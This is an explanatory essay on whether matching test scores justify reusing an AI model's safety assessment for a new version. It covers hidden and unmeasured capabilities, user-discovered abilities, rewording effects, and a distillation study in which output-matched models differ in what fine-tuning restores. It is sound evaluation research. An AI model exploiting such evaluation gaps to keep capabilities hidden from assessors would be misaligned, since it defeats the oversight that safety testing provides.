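# Equivalence between AI models: what matching test results leave unknown

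## What does it mean to call two models equivalent?

Companies that run AI language models update them several times a year. Before a release they test the model for dangerous abilities and harmful replies, and a full round of tests takes a lot of time and expert work. When an update looks minor, a company can run only some of the tests and, if the scores match the old ones, apply the old safety assessment to the new model. The company is then treating the two versions as equivalent. Whether that is justified depends on what "equivalent" means, and the word can mean at least five things.

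*GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is a recent example. It is OpenAI's system card (a company's safety report on a model) for new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI had released earlier versions of both in July. For biology and chemistry, it ran most of its tests on the August versions. For cybersecurity, it tested near-final copies and noted that it had added no new training aimed at cyber skills after that point. It ran no tests for "AI self-improvement", roughly the ability to speed up AI research, on the grounds that Sol had "similar capabilities to July release across several intelligence evaluations". OpenAI kept the risk ratings and safeguards from July.

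Anthropic had done something similar a year earlier. Its policy required a new full assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through it. In its *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company judged that Claude Opus 4.1 fell below this threshold and ran a shorter, voluntary set of tests, most of which gave results close to those of Claude Opus 4. In 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. This claim is one-sided ("no more capable than"), as is the "similarly safe or safer" test in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

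In practice, an updated model never matches the old one on every score. But even in the company's best case, where every score matches, would the assessment of the old model still hold for the new one?

### Models, versions and tests

A language model is a program whose replies depend on its weights, billions of numbers set by training. Given a text (the prompt), the program computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Because of this random picking, called sampling, the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs. A model's behavior on a prompt is therefore a probability distribution over replies, and a test score is an estimate from a few sampled replies.

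A model version is one particular set of weights. Companies make new versions cheaply by fine-tuning, which means training a little more after the long and expensive main run. The product name may stay the same. In August 2026, for example, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, used two different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. The reference model is the already assessed version against which a company compares a new one. The evaluation suite is the fixed set of tests run on both, along with its prompts, tools and scoring rules.

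Test results also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. An evaluator can reword the prompt, add worked examples, sample fifty replies and keep the best, or fine-tune the model on the task. They can also build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory or repeated attempts. This work takes money and skill, and there is no obvious point at which to stop. OpenAI wrote that its August results "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", because more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more.

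### Behaviour and capability

A model's behaviour is what it outputs for given inputs and settings, while its capability is what people can get it to do with a stated level of elicitation. Many people confused the two in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The March 2023 version told prime numbers from composite ones with 84% accuracy. The June version scored 51%, about the same as random guessing.

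Users who already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse took an early version of this work as proof. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 test numbers in that version were prime, so they also tried 500 composite numbers. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", and in most cases neither did the divisions needed to check. They argued that the capability had not changed, because neither model had much of it, and that fine-tuning had only changed which answer the model guessed. The 84% figure suggests that the March model could do somewhat better than guess. But Chen and colleagues themselves trace part of the drop to the June model's weaker response to prompts for step-by-step reasoning, which is also a change in behaviour. Either way, the drop in the score was poor evidence of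 a lost ability.

Safety assessors have to consider the opposite case, in which the scores stay the same while the capability changes. This can happen in two ways. Suppose a new version of a model has learned Welsh. If the evaluation suite doesn't test Welsh, then Welsh is an unmeasured capability, and more effort on the existing tests won't reveal it. If the suite does include a Welsh translation test, but the new version passes it only when the prompt includes three worked examples, then Welsh is a latent capability, which a simple request for a translation is too weak to elicit.

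Sometimes rewording a question is enough to bring out a latent capability. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty models the same questions in several wordings with the same meaning. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the median model got 37% of the questions right under some wordings and wrong under others. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the figure was 55%. A test that uses only one wording marks each of these questions right or wrong and does not show this variation.

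### Five claims of equivalence

Call the reference model A and the new version B. Someone who says that they are equivalent might mean any of the following.

1. Equal average scores: A and B get the same average on the evaluation suite.
2. Equal results on each item: A and B have the same chance of passing each single test.
3. Equal output distributions on the test prompts: for each prompt in the suite, A and B give every possible reply the same probability.
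4. Equal output distributions on all prompts: the same is true of every prompt that anyone could write. This is the claim closest to what computer scientists mean when they call two ordinary programs equivalent.
5. Equal capability under any elicitation: whatever anyone can get out of one model, by any method including fine-tuning, they can get out of the other with the same effort.

The claims get stronger down the list, except that the last does not strictly imply the one before it, because two models could have the same capabilities and still phrase their answers differently. It is simplest to read the last claim as an addition to the one before it, so that it means the outputs match on every prompt and the capabilities still match after people start changing the weights.

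Two models can have the same average score on a test and still give different answers to every question. Suppose a test has five history questions and five chemistry questions. If model A gets only the history questions right and model B gets only the chemistry questions right, both score 50%.

Two models can also have the same average score but differ in how consistently they answer. Suppose A always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while B solves every question half of the time. If a user gets five independent tries at each question, A still solves 50% of them, while B solves about 97% at least once (one minus a half to the fifth power). Faghih and colleagues found a milder form of this in two successive models, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B. Averaged over all wordings, their MMLU scores were within 0.1 points of each other. With five wordings per question, the older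 model was 10 points more likely to get all five right, and the newer one was 9.3 points more likely to get at least one right. This difference matters for safety assessments because a person who wants help with something dangerous can rephrase the request and needs only one success.

Next, suppose A and B pass all ten questions every time, but B ends each reply with a reference to a book that does not exist. If the scoring rule looks only at the final answer, the results match on every question even though the output distributions differ. An evaluator could add a rule against invented references, but other features would still go unscored. Comparing whole replies avoids having to choose which features to score. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this comparison as a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The auditor collects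 replies from a trusted copy of a model and from a commercial service that is supposed to run it, then compares the two sets.

Such a test covers only the kinds of prompts that the auditor sends. A and B could match exactly, including in their probabilities, on the ten test prompts and on everything else in English, while B is fluent in Welsh and A produces nonsense. The test would miss this difference, and real tests can have the same gap. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 replied harmlessly to single harmful requests 98.76% of the time, against 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. It ran those abridged tests only in English, so they would not have detected a difference that appeared only in other languages.

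To illustrate the last gap, suppose that B has learned Welsh and that its developer then trains it to answer Welsh prompts with the same nonsense A produces. The two models now give the same answers to every prompt in any language. But if someone fine-tunes both on a small amount of Welsh text, B soon becomes fluent again while A makes little progress.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built something very close to this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the measured difference between the two was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while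 the English-only model learned it slowly.

As a control, the researchers also trained a randomly initialized model to copy the same English-only outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so copying the outputs was not what made relearning fast. The fast relearning must have come from something that survived in the bilingual model's weights. The same pattern appeared when the hidden skill was multiplication and division. These models were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers matched them on large samples of text rather than on every possible prompt. Even so, models whose outputs agreed almost perfectly differed greatly in what a little fine-tuning could bring back.

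If two models give the same probabilities on every prompt, no method that only sends text and reads replies can tell them apart, including worked examples, repeated sampling and scaffolds. Any remaining difference would appear only when someone alters the weights or examines the model's internals. Equal outputs on all prompts would therefore be good enough for a model that people can reach only by sending it text. They would not be good enough if customers can fine-tune the model, the developer publishes the weights, or someone might steal them.

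### What test reports support, and what full equivalence needs

Evaluation reports usually support the claim that two models have equal average scores, and often only a loose version of it. When OpenAI compared Sol with ChatGPT's previous model on types of content that OpenAI forbids, it used "comparably" to mean that it found no statistically significant difference. A small test can easily produce that result. If one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 70 of a separate 100, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, though few people would call the two equal. To argue for equality, an evaluator has to fix an equivalence margin (the largest difference that will still count as none) before testing, and then show that the true difference is very likely smaller.

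Some reports do give results for individual test items. OpenAI listed thirteen simulated network attacks separately, counting each as passed if at least one of sixteen tries succeeded. But there it compared the August versions with older models, not with the July versions whose ratings they inherited.

Two models are fully equivalent only if the last claim on the list is true. The old assessment was a judgement about what people could do with the reference model, including people who try harder than the evaluators did. If test scores are a lower bound on capability, two models with equal scores have the same lower bound, but they may exceed it by different amounts.

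One could reasonably object that no two systems would ever meet such a standard. Faghih and colleagues found that, even with random sampling switched off, repeated runs of one model on the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, because of small irregularities in the software that runs it. So any usable claim of equivalence needs a margin. But a margin only allows for small differences that someone has measured, so it can't establish that two models are equivalent in Welsh if nobody has tested them in Welsh.

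A company might use three kinds of argument to go from matching scores to a stronger claim of equivalence. In a coverage argument, it claims that the tests reach so many of the possible inputs or abilities that no important difference could lie outside them. However, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem how to prove that a model lacks a capability without trying the whole input space. In an argument from elicitation effort, the company claims that the evaluators put enough money, computing power, skill and time into both models that nobody else is likely to get much more out of either. In an argument from distribution-level tests, it claims that because a two-sample test on whole replies finds no difference, none exists on the kinds of prompts the testers sampled.

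## What have users found in released models that evaluations missed?

Developers have more than once learned what their own models could do from the people who used them. Dario Amodei, who was vice president of research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, gave an example at a conference in February 2023, according to The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Amodei said that OpenAI found unexpected abilities in GPT-3 while still training it, such as speaking Italian and writing Python, but learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that it could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei said you have to "deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of what a model can do, and that a company could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks and not know it.

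If that is right, it is harder to justify applying an old safety assessment to a new version. How much weight the claim deserves depends on how reliable the users' reports are.

### When a find counts

People share impressive results and forget dull ones, so users' reports need checking. In 2020 a commenter on *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, a post about an early GPT-3 experiment, predicted that the examples that spread would be those where it was hardest to see how much of the work the human was doing.

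A find shows an ability that was in the model all along only if four things are true:

1. Same weights. The finder used the version that the developer tested and released, not a later update with the same name.
2. Replication. Other people get the result on that same version, with inputs of their own.
3. No leaked answers. The answer was not sitting in the prompt, the user's account or the training data. (Models get nearly all their abilities from training data, so what matters is whether the model had seen this particular answer.)
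4. No outside help. A search engine, a chess program or the person typing did not do the hard part.

A discovery that meets all four conditions is a latent capability if the usual prompts had failed to bring it out, and an unmeasured capability if nobody had tested for it.

### GPT-3 in July 2020

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to a small group of outside developers in June 2020. About a month later Sharif Shameem, cofounder of a company called Debuild, posted a tool that turned descriptions into web pages. Business Insider reported that Shameem typed a request for "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons", and GPT-3 wrote the code. On July 17 Shameem posted about a working app in React, a JavaScript library for web interfaces. The Post's report doesn't identify the tweet Amodei had in mind, but Shameem's fit the description.

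This find holds up well. Shameem could only send text to OpenAI's model, so the weights were OpenAI's own, and the surrounding software displayed the page but did not write it. Dynamically Typed's *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm* lists a second developer, Harley Turan, who also got GPT-3 to write React components. The capability seems to have gone unmeasured, since a plain request was enough to reveal it and OpenAI apparently hadn't made one.

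At the same time, some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model did better at arithmetic if a character in the story worked through the problem aloud. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists several such posts from players, two of them dated July 17, the same day as Shameem's app. *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* describes a more ambitious experiment, in which the experimenter tried to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by splitting the task in two. One running copy of the model returned the first number in the list while another kept the total. This worked for small sums and went wrong on larger ones. The experimenter also corrected mistakes along the way and twice asked again when the reply was not an answer, so the human did a fair share of the work.

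Researchers took much longer to write this up. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts nineteen months between the GPT-3 paper and the paper that made "chain-of-thought prompting" (asking for the reasoning before the answer) widely known, and concludes that it may not be possible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release. The nineteen months somewhat overstate the delay in discovering the trick, since players had it within weeks, but it took much longer for anyone to measure it and tell the field.

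In 2022 Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of short word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. But they tested text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further since 2020, so these scores fail the first condition as evidence about the original GPT-3. The 2020 posts concern the right model but give examples rather than scores. Together, the scores and posts are good evidence that the original GPT-3 had a latent capability, but they don't show how large it was.

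### Bengali, April 2023

The story that a Google model taught itself Bengali reached millions of people but did not hold up when checked. In April 2023 the CBS program *60 Minutes* reported that a Google program had adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google executive, said on air that the model could now translate all of Bengali after very little prompting in the language. Virtualization Review's *'Emergent Abilities'* repeated the claim, describing a model that "had taught itself a new language".

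Critics then found in Google's own paper on the model, PaLM, that the training data included Bengali. It made up only about 0.03% of the text, but PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so it saw roughly 200 million tokens of Bengali, or hundreds of books.

The claim does badly on the other conditions too. Google's own staff made the discovery, and outsiders had no general access to the model to repeat it. The weights were probably the same throughout, because a few prompts don't change them. A smaller claim is still quite plausible, that a model which had read some Bengali could translate it after a few examples without being trained specifically to translate. That would count as a latent capability. The case is also a useful warning for anyone comparing two versions of a model, since a tiny share of the training data was enough to produce a skill that surprised the company.

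### Chess, 2023 and 2024

On September 18, 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. That same day, Slatton (2023) reported that it played chess at a rating (Elo) of about 1800, the level of a good club player. It beat Stockfish, a chess program, set to play at about 1700 and lost respectably to it at 2000. Slatton had previously tried GPT-4 with long prompts, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, expecting it to play at about 1000, but it lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead.

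Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected the new model to an online chess site through a program that gave it the game so far, in the notation chess databases use, and asked for the next move. The model made no illegal moves in a few thousand. It also played well in positions that had never appeared online, which rules out copying. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Mathieu Acher tested the model over hundreds of games and found a similar rating, about 1750, but it made illegal moves in 16% of the games, so the early reports had overstated how reliably it followed the rules.

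Carlini also found that the ability depended on how the input looked. The same position can arise from a sensible game or an absurd one, and the model solved only about half as many puzzles when Carlini supplied an absurd history. An evaluator who happened to describe positions in an odd way would have underrated the model.

The instruct model and the chat models have different weights, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the chat models had hidden chess ability. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had already given a hint of such ability by putting ChatGPT at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt, at a time when people were sharing funny videos of its illegal moves. Stronger evidence came in November 2024, about six months after the release of GPT-4o, from experiments by the blogger Dynomight, which Willison (2024) summarized. Showing GPT-4o three examples of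 inputs with valid moves greatly improved its play, as did having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing one. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but prompting alone gave more convincing results, and it doesn't change the weights.

The skill plausibly came from the training data. OpenAI researchers had disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games in this notation, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. GPT-4o's chess skill is probably the clearest latent capability among these examples. Many people had tested the chat models on chess, and the models had done badly because the usual prompts were poor.

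### Olympiad problems, July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year, worth 42 points in total. In July 2025, MathArena gave the new problems to several leading models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 13 points (31%), below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. It scored this low even though MathArena had sampled 32 answers to each problem and graded the best-looking ones.

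Within days Huang and Yang reported that the same model could solve five of the six problems, enough for gold. They had it write a solution, improve it, and then grade its own work strictly, repeating this until the solution passed. Google had made the model generally available about a month earlier. The problems were too new to be in its training data, and no outside program supplied any mathematics. The main weakness is that in their first runs the researchers gave the model a little help on two of the problems by suggesting a method, such as induction.

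This case is interesting because the first evaluators had been careful. Two competent teams tested the same model on the same problems in the same week and reached very different conclusions about it. Controlled experiments can measure the gains from better elicitation more precisely.

### Naming an author, April 2026

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Piper (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 shortly after its release. Piper pasted in 125 words from an unpublished political column and asked who had written them, and Claude named Piper. It did so again for a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay written fifteen years earlier. ChatGPT also identified Piper from the film review and the application essay, but guessed other writers for the column and the school report. Gemini named someone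 else in every test for which Piper gives its answer.

Piper tried to rule out leaks. The memory feature was off, and the account held no personal details. A friend got the same result for the column on a different computer, and the result also held over a direct connection to the model that bypasses the app. For the film review, the prompt included an instruction not to search the web. One reader first got other writers' names, then realized they came from a list of favorite authors in the reader's own settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

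Other people repeated the test on their own writing. Stevens, who describes himself as a minor blogger, reports in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) that Claude reliably named him from his prose, even though it said it knew nothing about him when asked directly. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who found that Claude needed 1,441 words of an abandoned romance novel to identify her, and 1,132 words of a science fiction one.

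A commenter on Piper's article pointed out that Piper has publicly asked AI models to guess authors before, so "Kelsey Piper" might be a good guess whenever someone asks a model to name an author. That could account for some of the correct guesses, including the one about the old application essay, which Piper admits also contained a clue about high school debating, but it can't account for the Stevens or McArdle cases. The limits of the ability are clearer than its cause. Claude failed to name Piper's friends who had published little, though it sometimes named other people in the same social circle. Stevens got it to identify another blogger from a long extract but not from much shorter ones. Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that the effect threatens only people with a lot of public writing, which fits these results so far.

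This case is the closest to the comparison a safety assessor has to make. A week before Piper's article, the previous version, Opus 4.6, had firmly attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer. One wrong answer doesn't show that the older model lacked the ability, and a better prompt might have revealed it. But unless a test happened to use unpublished prose, a company could have run every standard test on both versions without learning that one of them could identify an anonymous writer.

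### Minecraft, October 2026

The most recent example needed several copies of a model working together. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) describes a paper in which four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished the game by killing its final monster. They played for just over a day, wrote 2,783 JavaScript programs and used about $520 worth of tokens. The researchers believe no AI agents had done this unaided before.

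The agents wrote the programs themselves, so the tools did not do the hard part. Guides to killing the dragon are all over the web, but a guide can't supply the right moves in a particular world. This is a single result, and the replication condition is still open. The run cost $520, which is tiny next to what companies spend on testing, so what had been missing was the idea of letting four agents run freely for a day, not the money.

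### Why users get there first

Users find abilities that evaluators miss in large part because there are many more users. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would think of the prompt that reveals some ability. A team of fifty evaluators would have about a 0.05% chance of including such a person, while a million users would include about ten. The real rate is unknown for any given ability, and estimating what remains unseen is also hard.

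Users also have different goals and materials from evaluators. Evaluators work from a list of worrying skills. Nobody writing that list in 2020 would have included doing arithmetic better when a fictional character explains it, but people playing a game with talking characters soon noticed this. The authorship test requires unpublished writing, which a public benchmark can't contain, and Piper had many unpublished drafts.

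Users find more with time, but some discoveries come quickly. They found gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess ability within a day, and the GPT-3 discoveries took weeks. Time matters most when somebody has to invent a method first. People can do more with an old model as prompts, scaffolds and checking procedures improve, even though its weights stay the same. A safety assessment done with last year's methods can therefore go out of date even if the company never changes the model.

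User reports are still an unreliable way to test a model. Users rarely record their failures, so a few striking successes may come from many unremarkable attempts. They also have reasons not to share the findings that matter most for safety. Someone who discovers that a model is good at breaking into computers, for example, may prefer not to post about it. A lack of user reports is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it lacks a harmless one, such as playing chess well.

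### Running the search before release

Companies have tried to get some of this benefit early by letting their own staff experiment with models. In *Hackathons and Model Capabilities*, Mayne describes putting new models in a shared Slack channel and holding hackathons, short events where people build whatever they like. That is how Mayne discovered that a GPT-3 model could write Mermaid, a simple code for drawing diagrams. Others got models to produce spreadsheets, and Mayne got a file for a 3D printer, which came out as a plain block. With GPT-4, Mayne ran a loop in which the model kept inventing and coding small apps, producing about a hundred. Mayne found that no single person, however inventive, matched a group of imaginative people trying different things.

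Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, replaced the group with a model. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The method keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with a few trivial ones, and repeats four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of the archive and writes a new family of tasks as Python code, with instructions and a scoring rule. It checks its own work and adjusts the difficulty to what the subject can do.
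2. The program finds the most similar tasks already in the archive, and the scientist discards the new one if it is not "interestingly new" by comparison.
3. The subject attempts the task several times, reasoning step by step. Code scores the answers where there is one right answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
4. The program files the result, as a discovered capability if the subject solves the task consistently and as a failure if it consistently doesn't.

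With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about ten cents a task. Some results were odd, such as GPT-4o solving a logic puzzle with 17 clues but getting a sequence of three simple sums wrong.

The researchers then asked people to check a sample, and the participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Measured against the human verdicts, the automatic scoring had an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Lu and colleagues call that high, but a scorer that passed every answer would have reached 0.88, because people judged GPT-4o's answer right about 79% of the time. The automatic scoring caught only about a fifth of the answers that people marked wrong, and people disagreed with most of its own "wrong" verdicts. The participants must have made mistakes too, especially on the hard tasks. Still, the method seems much better at creating tasks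 than at grading answers.

The search was still finding new tasks after 5,000 rounds, when around 20% of those proposed counted as new. Repeated runs with the same scientist gave similar collections of tasks. But when Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, it produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, many of them in areas that the GPT-4o scientist had not explored. The similarity between repeated runs therefore reflected which tasks the scientist tended to propose as much as what the subject could do.

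Such a tool can compare two versions of a model either by giving the new version the tasks generated for the old one or by running a new search on the new version. Lu and colleagues tried both methods with Llama3-8B, a weaker model than GPT-4o. On the 1,330 tasks generated for GPT-4o, Llama3-8B did worse in nearly every area. A new search with Llama3-8B as the subject produced 1,395 tasks, including simple ones that it failed in ways the first archive had not been designed to catch. A company that only reran the old model's archive on a new version would be using a larger fixed evaluation suite. A new search, preferably with several different scientist models, could find behavior that the old version did not have.

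Even then it would probably have missed most of what users found. The experiments covered single exchanges in text, with step-by-step reasoning as the only special elicitation. A scientist model could easily propose a chess game, but unless it also chose the bare game record as the format, GPT-4o would have looked as bad at chess as it did to other testers. The Minecraft result took four agents and a day of play. The authorship test needed private writing by a real person, which the scientist model does not have. Lu and colleagues recommend the method as an addition to existing safety and capability tests.

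## How can two models get the same scores and still differ?

A test suite can't detect an ability that nobody thought to test for, such as recognizing the author of an unpublished column. Two models can also get the same scores while differing on things the suite does test. This can happen because a score is an average over many questions, and each question usually has only one wording. Some tests are so easy or so hard that every model gets the same result, and some mostly measure something other than what their names suggest.

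### Gains and losses that cancel

When a company updates a model, the new version usually fixes some of the old one's mistakes and makes some new ones. The change in the score reflects only the difference between the number of mistakes fixed and the number introduced.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted the new mistakes in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When Meta updated Llama-3 8B to Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But Llama-3.1 missed 277 (29.1%) of the 951 questions that Llama-3 had answered correctly, and correctly answered about 260 that Llama-3 had missed. The other four updates raised accuracy on this test by 1.8 to 14.2 points, yet the new models still missed 25% to 29% of the questions the old ones had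 answered correctly.

Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since Llama-3 got only about a third of the questions right and the researchers ran each model once. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) dealt with this by asking each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. He counted a question as changed only if the shift was larger than random variation between samples would normally produce, a method clinical psychologists use to judge whether a single patient has improved. The average score rose by 1.6 points from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1. Llama-3.1 did reliably better on 11% of the questions and reliably worse on 10%, with no reliable change on about 79%. On the questions that changed, it typically gave about five more or five fewer correct answers out of ten.

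Cacioli also checked how well a single run detects these changes. A quarter of the changes it flagged were noise, and it missed 42% of the real ones. A count like Sheng and Lu's therefore includes some false alarms, but it leaves out real changes too. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because a question that the old model nearly always got right can only get worse. That doesn't explain why Llama-3.1 lost ground in physics while gaining in economics, law and psychology, or why the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 lost ground in law instead. (For the questions that were not always right or always wrong in both Llama versions, Cacioli gives the share that changed as 45% in one place and 62% in another. The lower figure fits the totals above.)

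Two models can get exactly the same score on a test while getting different questions right. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and then report that its scores hardly changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one test. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, compression changed 17% of the answers from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. Such an exact balance is more likely to happen by chance on a small test. Across the 145 ties, the median change was 7% of the questions.

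None of these three studies tested safety behavior, but the same arithmetic applies to any test. A new version could refuse the same share of harmful requests as the old one while refusing different requests, and it would be hard to guess which ones without retesting. Sheng and Lu looked for an easy-to-compute sign that an answer would become wrong after an update, such as the old model's low confidence in it, but no single sign worked across tasks and updates.

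### One wording per question

A benchmark usually asks each question in one wording, but users phrase the same request in many ways. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from four benchmarks and tested 13 models on them with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points. But answers to up to 23% of the questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse, and the same model gave conflicting answers to different wordings of up to 47% of them.

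Faghih and colleagues then built a measure around this in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*. They define the accessibility of a question as the probability that a model gets it right when someone picks a wording at random from the reasonable wordings with the same meaning. Nobody can list all of those, so they estimate accessibility as the share of tested wordings that the model gets right. Call that share *a*. Three numbers then describe a model on a whole benchmark:

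- Mean accessibility is the average of *a* over all the questions. It is the chance of success on a random question in a random wording.
- Access@k is the average of 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ. It is the chance that at least one of k random wordings succeeds.
- Reliable@k is the average of *a*ᵏ. It is the chance that all k wordings succeed.

In the earlier example, model A always solves the same half of the questions, and model B solves every question half of the time. For A, *a* is 1 on half of the questions and 0 on the others, so its score stays at 50% with more attempts. For B, *a* is 0.5 on every question, so its Reliable@5 is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

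| | Mean accessibility | Access@2 | Reliable@2 | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 75% | 25% | 97% | 3% |

Access@k usually matters most to a safety assessor, since a person with bad intentions needs only one success. B's Access@k is almost twice A's. A business that runs a model unattended would care more about Reliable@k and would prefer A.

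The table also shows a trade-off between Access@2 and Reliable@2. They always add up to twice the mean accessibility, so if two models have the same mean, the one ahead on Access@2 is behind on Reliable@2 by the same amount. Faghih and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of attempts. For each model, they plot the share of questions whose accessibility is at least a given threshold, as the threshold rises from 0 to 1. If two models have equal means and their curves cross once, the same model is ahead on Access@k and behind on Reliable@k for every k.

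The researchers measured how often this happens in real models using six benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, general knowledge and the use of software tools, with 18 to 21 models on each. GPT-4.1-mini wrote rewordings of the questions. The researchers removed near copies, had two other models check that the meaning was the same, and kept only questions with at least five valid wordings. The median was seven to ten wordings per question. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs they reviewed.

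Mean accessibility was within 2 points for 118 pairs of models, not counting one benchmark on which nearly every model failed. In 53% of those pairs, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders. The trade-off makes such reversals likely whenever the means are almost equal, and many of the gaps between the models' scores were tiny. The gaps on both measures were larger than 2 points in only 11 pairs, and in 8 of those both were statistically significant. The largest case was the pair described earlier, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B on MMLU. The 95% intervals for its gaps were 6.3 to 13.8 points in Reliable@5 and 5.8 to 12.8 points in Access@5, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either.

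A smaller experiment compared rewording a question with repeating it, using four models that answered seven wordings of each question five times each. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. Five attempts with different wordings raised Access@5 by 1 to 10 points over five attempts with one wording. An evaluator who samples one prompt many times and counts any success will therefore tend to underestimate what a persistent user could get by rewording it.

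Faghih and colleagues call a question "latent" for a model if the model got at least one of its wordings right, though "reachable" is clearer because this includes questions the model gets right every time. They compared models before and after 119 changes, such as a switch to a larger model or to step-by-step reasoning. The share of questions a model could reach and the share it got right in every wording often changed independently of its accuracy. In 19 of the comparisons, accuracy changed by at most one point, yet the accessibility of a median 18% of the questions changed. Some of that is noise, since running the same model twice on GSM8K changed the accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions.

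Measuring all this need not take more runs than an ordinary test. On the four benchmarks with 600 or more questions, testing two wordings of each question in a random half took the same number of runs as a normal evaluation and usually came within 5 points of the full result for mean accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Suppose two versions of a model both correctly translate all ten simple sentences in a Welsh test. One version might also be able to translate poetry while the other struggles with anything longer than a short note, but both would score 100%. This is a ceiling effect. The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. If both versions fail every task in a set of difficult cyberattacks, one may still be much closer to succeeding.

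Real benchmarks contain many such questions. Cacioli had to set aside 1,048 of the 2,000 questions for the Llama pair, and 1,348 for the Qwen pair, because both versions were always right or always wrong on them. More than half of the questions could not show a change, but every question counted toward the score.

Harder questions are the obvious way to tell apart models that score near the maximum on a test, but rewording the easy ones also helps. Many models now score close to the maximum on GSM8K, and the median model in the study by Faghih and colleagues scored 93.8%. The median share of questions that a model got right in every wording was 77.8%. Four models whose accuracy was within 2.8 points of each other differed by up to 11.1 points on this stricter measure.

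### Tests that measure something else

Two models may get the same score on a test called "bias" and still differ a lot in how biased they are, if the test mostly measures something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such tests by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and compared how each one ranked the models. If two tests both measure bias, their rankings should be similar to each other and less similar to the ranking from a reasoning test.

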